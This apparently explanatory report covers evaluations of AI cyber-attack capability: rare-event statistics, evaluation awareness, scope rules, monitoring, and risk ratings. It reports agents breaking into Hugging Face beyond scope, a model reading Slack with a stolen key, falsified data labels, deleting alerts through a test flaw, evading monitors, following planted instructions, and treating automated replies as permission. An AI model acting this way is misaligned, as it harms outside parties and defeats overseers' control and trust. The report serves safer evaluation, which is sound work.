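*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) applies a similar test to more models and records how far each run gets, from early stages with no outside effects to the delivery of malicious code. Most models completed the attack in some runs, and Mythos 5 completed it most often. Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its transcript, so its measured rate may be too low.

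Some of the models that held back wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. A model that stops only when an attack looks too difficult may go ahead once it becomes more capable. The written reasons were often mixed or unclear, so they give only a rough idea of how common each one was.

### The effect of the production harness

In OpenAI's earlier experiment on ExploitGym, a production harness and system prompt could cut attacks on outside infrastructure to under 1 per cent of the baseline rate. The baseline runs used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. OpenAI calls the production harness Codex's in one passage and ChatGPT's in another.

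That figure is relative to the baseline rate. If the baseline were 50 per cent, a fall to 1 per cent of it would still leave one attack in 200 runs. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. An evaluator would also need to measure how often agents succeed within scope, since a harness that made agents stop sooner would reduce attacks too.

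### What a clean result can show

Let p be the chance of an out-of-scope attack in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attack in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, an evaluator can set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no attacks, the 95 per cent upper limit on the attack rate is about 1 per cent, because at any higher rate, 300 clean runs would occur less than one time in 20. At a rate of 1 per cent, a developer that starts 20,000 runs, as OpenAI did in July, could still expect about 200 attacks. By the same formula, OpenAI would need about 600 clean runs with the production harness to show that the rate had fallen from a baseline of 50 per cent to below 0.5 per cent.

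Suppose the true rate of attacks is 1 in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no attacks in 300 runs is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97 per cent. With 30,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. Running that many would cost about $1.04 million at $34.55 per run, which is what Wang and colleagues estimated for each GPT-5.5 attempt at ExploitGym.

The system card includes an example of a rare failure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times with Astra, it would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

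Evaluators can save money by concentrating on dangerous situations. In a hypothetical example, one run in 500 combines an unsolvable task with a reachable outside system, and the agent attacks in 5 per cent of those runs, so its overall attack rate is 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator creates that situation in all 300 test runs, it should see about 15 attacks, and can divide the measured rate by 500 to estimate the overall rate. But this works only for situations that somebody has thought to test. Help Net Security reports that AISI describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent unsolved problem.

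OpenAI has also tested behaviour over a much broader set of tasks. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra write a new one while a language model simulated the tools. An AI monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

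If the two models had the same underlying rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such comparisons. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The method also replays only the last turn, so it can't show what an agent would do after hours of failure.

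### When the agent suspects a test

AISI defines evaluation awareness as a model recognising that it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour as a result. This could make the measured rate of out-of-scope action too low if the agent behaves well because it expects someone to judge it, or too high if it attacks only because it believes the victims are imaginary.

Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. Its overall attack rate of 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs) doesn't show whether suspecting a simulation made it more or less likely to attack. If, hypothetically, Astra suspected a simulation in half of the runs, all 60 attacks could have come from that half, which would mean it attacked in 24 per cent of the runs where it was suspicious and in none of the others. The attacks could also all have come from the other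 half, which would reverse those rates. AISI is running further experiments on this effect.

It helps to look only at runs in which the agent shows no suspicion of being tested, but an agent can suspect a test without writing that down. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model did so, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all cases. The test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate.

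Apollo found expressed awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. OpenAI checked its coding simulation by showing a model a real transcript and a simulated one and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50 per cent of the time.

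Agents can still learn a lot about their evaluators from inside a sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite initial countermeasures.

### Writing the scope down

Stating the scope more clearly in writing has the best experimental support of any test-design choice. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt in the July tests named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but set no limits on internet use. In the later simulation, AISI compared instructions with this kind of gap to instructions that more explicitly ruled out the internet. Out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) with the first set to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) with the second. The 95 per cent interval for the lower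 rate is about 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

A clear rule is not enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had one. Such a rule lowers measured capability only slightly, because the agent can still use every method that the evaluator wants to test. The exception is when the rule forbids a method that real attackers use, such as deceiving people. Evaluators would have to measure that method separately, with simulated victims.

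Evaluators should also specify in the scope what happens when an agent asks for permission. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A reply that refused anything outside the written scope would give the agent no basis for assuming approval. This suggestion is untested, but the change would take almost no effort.

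### Solvable tasks and a way to give up

Correlations and incidents link impossible tasks to misbehaviour, so evaluators have reason to check that every task can be solved. To do this, they can keep a working solution for each task and run it against the target before the test begins.

Evaluators who apply this check can lose a lot of information about the strongest models. Limiting ExploitGym to the 700 tasks that OpenAI's models have solved would remove those on which a new model could show the most progress. Zero Energy, which has no planned route, would fail the check completely. Evaluators can keep such tests but contain them more strictly. Mathur reports that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

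The case for accepting "cannot be solved" as an answer rests on argument, not experiments. On most benchmarks, an agent scores zero whether it gives up or keeps trying and fails, so the scoring gives it no reason to stop. The evaluator could instead give one point for a solution, one for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and none for a wrong report. An agent that sees a 60 per cent chance that the task is impossible and a 10 per cent chance of solving it would then expect a higher score from reporting it as impossible. To score these reports, the evaluator needs to know which tasks are impossible, so it would have to include some that it had deliberately made unsolvable.

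The drawback is that agents may give up on tasks they could have solved, as Claude Opus 4.7 already did on ExploitGym. The exit also has to work, which it didn't in Anthropic's January case.

### Budgets and shared services

Evaluators could raise reasoning budgets in stages, starting every agent on a small budget, checking its transcript, and extending the run only if the agent had stayed in scope. The correlation between larger reasoning budgets and use of the message board supports this approach only indirectly, because it doesn't show causation or test the stages themselves.

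Keeping the budget low throughout would understate a model's ability. AISI has found that raising the budget changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Raising it in stages mostly avoids the underestimate if well-behaved agents eventually get the full budget. The checks take time, and the evaluator has to report stopped runs separately, because counting them as ordinary failures would make the model look weaker than it is.

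The evidence for separating runs is stronger. Both OpenAI's and AISI's agents used things that other agents had left behind. In OpenAI's message-board test, Sol followed the planted instructions in about half of the runs, so shared messages can change what an agent does. Separating runs also makes the formulas for rare events more reliable, because those formulas assume that runs are independent.

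Evaluators can give each run its own copy of the software it needs, which costs money but should barely reduce the agent's ability. However, separate copies prevent evaluators from measuring what many agents could do together. To measure that, a separate test could give a group of agents a shared board inside a sealed network.

### Stopping a test and warning those affected

The evidence for giving staff the authority to stop a test comes from incidents. AISI's staff ended its runs within an hour, while OpenAI's staff let a misbehaving run continue in June. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the agents.

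The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1 per cent of the runs in one pass through ExploitGym, the evaluator would have to repeat about nine runs. The false alarms would lower the score only slightly unless the monitor stopped the strongest runs more often, which is possible because skilled attacks may look more alarming.

Notifying affected people lets them cancel stolen credentials and look for further damage, though it can't prevent the first intrusion and has no effect on measured capability. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, then worked with the company to remove what the agents had left and inform the users the agents had contacted. Evaluators can prepare by recording which network addresses each run uses, so that they can quickly tell a victim whether their agents were responsible.

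### What the organisations changed and paused

OpenAI first cut off all outbound network access from the research system where the agents had run, and later removed the shared package service from that system. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It kept its internal version of ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically restart lower-risk cyber tests. OpenAI says it now approves each type of work separately, with checks on network access, prompts and monitoring.

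In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It added isolated test environments and tighter limits on network and tool access for its more capable models. It also paused Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls, and made passing alignment tests a condition of internal use. OpenAI now lists unauthorised action by the model as a risk, alongside misuse by people.

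OpenAI's new monitoring rules address the June mistake more directly. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. These rules depend on the monitor detecting the problem, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when evaluators told it to try.

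Anthropic widened the search of its past transcripts and agreed to a METR investigation.

AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models when it stopped its tests in July. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is adding live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable, and finer network controls on its cyber ranges. Offline tests are less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. Astra's success on Zero Energy shows that a strong model can still score highly offline, but not how much better it would have done with internet access.

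Guidance for other evaluators is still at an early stage. On October 1, 2026, AISI published an update on the security of its own tests and the work that remains. A second publication, on October 12, described the technical practices that AISI thinks leading AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them.

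## What does a test score say about attacks in the real world?

A well-run test can show whether an agent is able to carry out an attack, but the score says little about the other conditions a real attack needs to succeed. The model or its user must attempt the attack. The attacker needs access to the target and to a version of the model that will cooperate, and the defenders must fail to stop the attack in time.

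### From a score to an intrusion

The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI told the model to attack, so the result doesn't measure how often the model or its users would try. AISI also gave the agent access by starting it inside the network, which nobody was defending. Anthropic had given the model to partners, as The Decoder reports, but had not released it to the public.

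AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers the earlier version, concludes that the model can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has gained access to the network. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model can attack well-defended systems.

A rough formula shows how much the other conditions matter:

successful intrusions = attempts × share with access × success rate without defenders × share that defenders fail to stop

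In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and have the access they need in 5 per cent of them. The model succeeds in 60 per cent of undefended cases, and defenders stop 90 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That gives 3 intrusions a year. If a better model raises the success rate to 90 per cent, the number rises to 4.5. If the success rate stays at 60 per cent but attackers have access in half of their attempts, it rises to 30.

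In practice, the conditions affect one another. A more capable model may find its own way into a network, avoid detection for longer and make attacks cheap enough to attract more attackers. When scores rise, harm can therefore increase much more than one would expect from the success rate alone.

Access to a model depends partly on commercial decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes GPT-5.5 as almost as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses.

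OpenAI measures one part of this barrier by testing its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent matters because an attacker can keep trying new prompts, although the product also has filters that this test may not reflect.

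Restrictions also become less useful as models that anyone can download catch up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a newsletter article from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites estimates by AISI and Irregular that place the hacking ability of one such model, GLM-5.2, between that of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models came out four to seven months before GLM-5.2. The lag behind Mythos Preview and Sol could be longer, because those models were well ahead of the earlier trend.

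### What the tests leave out

Some differences between tests and real attacks make a score too high as a guide to what happens in the real world, and others make it too low. The direction often depends on the attacker and the target.

| Feature of the test | Likely error when applied to real attacks |
|---|---|
| No active defenders or defensive software | Too high for a well-defended target |
| No penalty for setting off alerts | Too high, because the agent can keep making noisy attempts |
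| The evaluator supplies the vulnerability | Too high for an attacker who has to find one, but too low for one who is free to use an easier flaw |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary users, but closer for those who can get round the safeguards |
| A fixed budget | Too low for attackers who can spend more, too high for those who can't afford as much |
| One agent working alone | Too low for a coordinated group |
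| One assigned target | Too low for an attacker who can choose the weakest of many |

AISI acknowledges the first two problems in its own ranges and plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simulated network with some of these features, which temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once. In early attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alerts, used an oversight in the test to delete them, and then retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar methods without success and failed the scenario.

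OpenAI's scoring of these networks also makes the lack of a penalty more important. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 10 per cent chance of success each time would pass 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent, of such scenarios. If each failed attempt had a 20 per cent chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack, the model's chance of succeeding before that happened would fall to about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 per cent.

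The company also notes that its simulated networks contain fewer distractions than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. Its capture-the-flag puzzles leave out much of a real campaign, such as deceiving people, disguising the attack and adapting to the defenders.

An attacker who can choose among many targets may do far better than a test suggests. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into any one company. If it tries 300 similar companies, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A test score could therefore understate the danger to small companies as a group, even if it overstates the danger to one well-defended bank.

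### The break-in as evidence of capability

The agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 overcame several difficulties that most tests leave out. They attacked live production systems from outside and found flaws on their own, while the company monitored its network. OpenAI said in its first statement that the incident implied that the abilities AISI had measured "do apply in real-world settings". It added that the models had found new ways to attack real systems without the source code, which ExploitGym supplies.

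The incident is strong evidence that such an attack is possible, but poor evidence of how often one would succeed. The attack took about 700 agents without the usual safeguards, some with very large budgets, and outsiders can't estimate what a similar attack would cost a criminal.

People studied this attack because it succeeded, so it is also a selected case. OpenAI mentions other exploitation attempts that failed but doesn't give a total. The 700 agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials, so counting each one as a separate success would be a mistake.

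Hugging Face may also have been easier to attack than many companies. Its service processes files that strangers upload, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed online. A company with neither weakness would give agents fewer ways to start an attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents, but only after they had copied private source code. Whether a defence failed depends on what the attacker needed to achieve before someone intervened.

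### Did the attack require a new capability?

The day after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to carry it out should not have surprised anyone, even if the details were hard to predict. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a later piece by the same author, summarises this as a claim that the attack required no jump beyond the known abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

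The argument combines evidence from several tests. ExploitGym and ExploitBench showed that models could turn known flaws into working attacks, and AISI's ranges showed that models could take over a simulated company network. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests required models to find unknown flaws, and Sol found several in widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws in the July attack, and argued that models had already shown they could find and combine such flaws.

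Sol's agents carried out parts of the attack in July, which partly supports this. But they could build on other agents' discoveries, so their work doesn't show that Sol could have completed the break-in without the research model.

A later result makes that less certain. Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Zero Energy may be harder to break into than Hugging Face was, but these failures suggest that success in AISI's earlier ranges was not enough to predict success against a better-defended network.

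None of the tests in Epoch AI's argument measured what hundreds of agents could do together over several days. A single agent with every skill an attack requires may still fail at one of its many stages. A group can do much better if its members share the results of successful stages and need to repeat only the failed stages.

The argument was also made with hindsight, and it would be more convincing if somebody had used the same benchmarks before July to estimate how likely such an attack was. Still, the general danger was foreseeable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks from its models, had warned more than a year earlier that a model capable of long autonomous work might get past sandboxes and monitoring.

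Epoch AI is probably right that no single skill in the attack was new. The claim that existing tests had already shown the capacity for the whole campaign is less convincing. Evaluators could test that claim by running Sol against a sealed copy of a defended network, first as separate agents and then, with the same total budget, as a group with a shared message board. If the separate agents succeeded about as often as the group, coordination would have added little to the abilities already known.

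Evidence from defensive work also shows how hard it is to connect scores with real-world effects. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), also writing for Epoch AI, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. But they could not tell how much it had improved the discovery of flaws in practice, because reports of new flaws rose just as spending surged. The July article treats the rise in serious flaws reported and fixed as evidence that the strongest models have mostly helped defenders so far. The earlier analysis is a reason to be cautious about how much of that rise to credit to better models.

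### How OpenAI turns evidence into a risk level

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for hacking ability. Each threshold has two conditions, and a model reaches the threshold by meeting either one.

A model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

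A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. If the model is Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development.

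GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model met the definition, but did not claim to have shown that it did. The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three.

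The evidence for the three skills was uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated-network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its score on the hardest capture-the-flag puzzles did not improve. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in real web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about 3 of 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. OpenAI considers strong results on all three benchmarks necessary for a High rating, but not sufficient.

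In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86 per cent of the network-attack challenges and 53 per cent of the evasion challenges, but solved none of the longer scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model's High rating as a cautious approach to deployment that early warning signs can trigger.

This approach makes sense when a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile if

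p × L > C

If L is 50 times C, safeguards are worthwhile even if the model has only a 3 per cent chance of having the ability. A High rating can therefore be a sensible decision even if it isn't strong evidence that the model is above the threshold.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out a Critical level for the model. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

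Its evidence included Astra's results on ExploitBench and on the newer set of browser flaws. While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer. It also gained full control of a machine running a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

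These demonstrations are much stronger than the February results, but the published examples still fall short of the definition. They cover browsers and one operating system, while the definition requires success in many critical systems "without human intervention". In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's Amelia Glaese says that Astra can work without a person guiding each step, which doesn't rule out a person choosing the target and preparing the tools. OpenAI may have broader evidence that it hasn't published.

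Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports both Astra's Critical rating and its score of 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. The rating doesn't mean that Astra succeeds at most hacking tasks, because a model could fail more than half of a benchmark and still break into enough important systems to be dangerous.

Astra was not involved in the July attack, so the attack is not direct evidence of its abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the attack and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments that both made stronger safeguards more urgent.

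In July, the agents planned and carried out a complete attack on production systems that OpenAI calls hardened. This resembles the second condition for Critical, yet OpenAI had rated Sol only High. The ratings are defensible because nobody gave the agents that goal and the research model carried out most of the attack. But the conditions describe what "a model" can do, and it is unclear whether that means one agent or hundreds of cooperating copies. If OpenAI rates a model mainly by testing single agents, it may underestimate what a group can do.

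The ratings affect what OpenAI does, though not always in the way its framework originally set out. The 2025 version said OpenAI would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. Its announcement doesn't say whether those controls met the framework's standard.

### Should evaluators test with the safeguards off?

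To decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be if they failed. OpenAI's framework therefore requires tests that approximate the full ability an attacker could get from the model. These tests use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

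Leaving the safeguards on can also produce a misleadingly low score. Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly interrupt long tasks, including ones unrelated to hacking. An evaluator might count such an interruption as a lack of skill.

Evaluators can test a model with and without its safeguards and publish both scores. Both tests are needed, because a test with safeguards estimates what ordinary customers can do but doesn't show what happens when the safeguards fail. Critics can object that tests without safeguards exaggerate the risk to the public, because ordinary customers never use the model that way. OpenAI makes a similar point about the July incident. A large difference between the two scores would show how much the public's safety depends on the safeguards.

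The danger to other people is a more serious objection. Sealing the test environment may not remove it, since OpenAI also believed that its environment was isolated. A version trained to refuse almost nothing would also be dangerous if stolen, because the thief would not have to get around its refusals. Encryption and strict access controls reduce that risk but do not eliminate it.

Evaluators can avoid some of this danger by switching off only the safeguards that hide the ability they want to measure. A filter that blocks exploit writing would invalidate ExploitGym's results, but a monitor that blocks attacks on anything except the assigned target need not affect the score of an agent that attacks only that target. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product's reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. That model might block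 the assigned attack too, so evaluators would need to give it the test's scope. It could also make mistakes or be deceived, so evaluators would still need the sandbox.

The need to measure a model's full ability justifies removing refusals and misuse filters during a test, but not the controls that keep an agent away from other people's systems.

### What particular results support

A result can support one claim without supporting another that sounds similar.

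| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts | The model can take over a weakly defended network when somebody directs it and gives it access | It would succeed against 60 per cent of real companies |
| Mythos Preview passed 17.5 per cent of ExploitGym tasks | It can turn some known flaws into working attacks | More than four in five real targets are safe from it |
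| OpenAI's filters stopped every GPT-5.5 attempt at ExploitGym | The filters can block openly stated requests of this kind | GPT-5.5 can't write exploits, or nobody can get round the filters |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | A large group with generous budgets can break into a live company | One agent with an ordinary customer account could do the same |
| OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold | Tests proved that it had |
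| OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical | OpenAI judged its ability dangerous enough to require safeguards during development | Astra is likely to attack anyone, or could defeat any defence |
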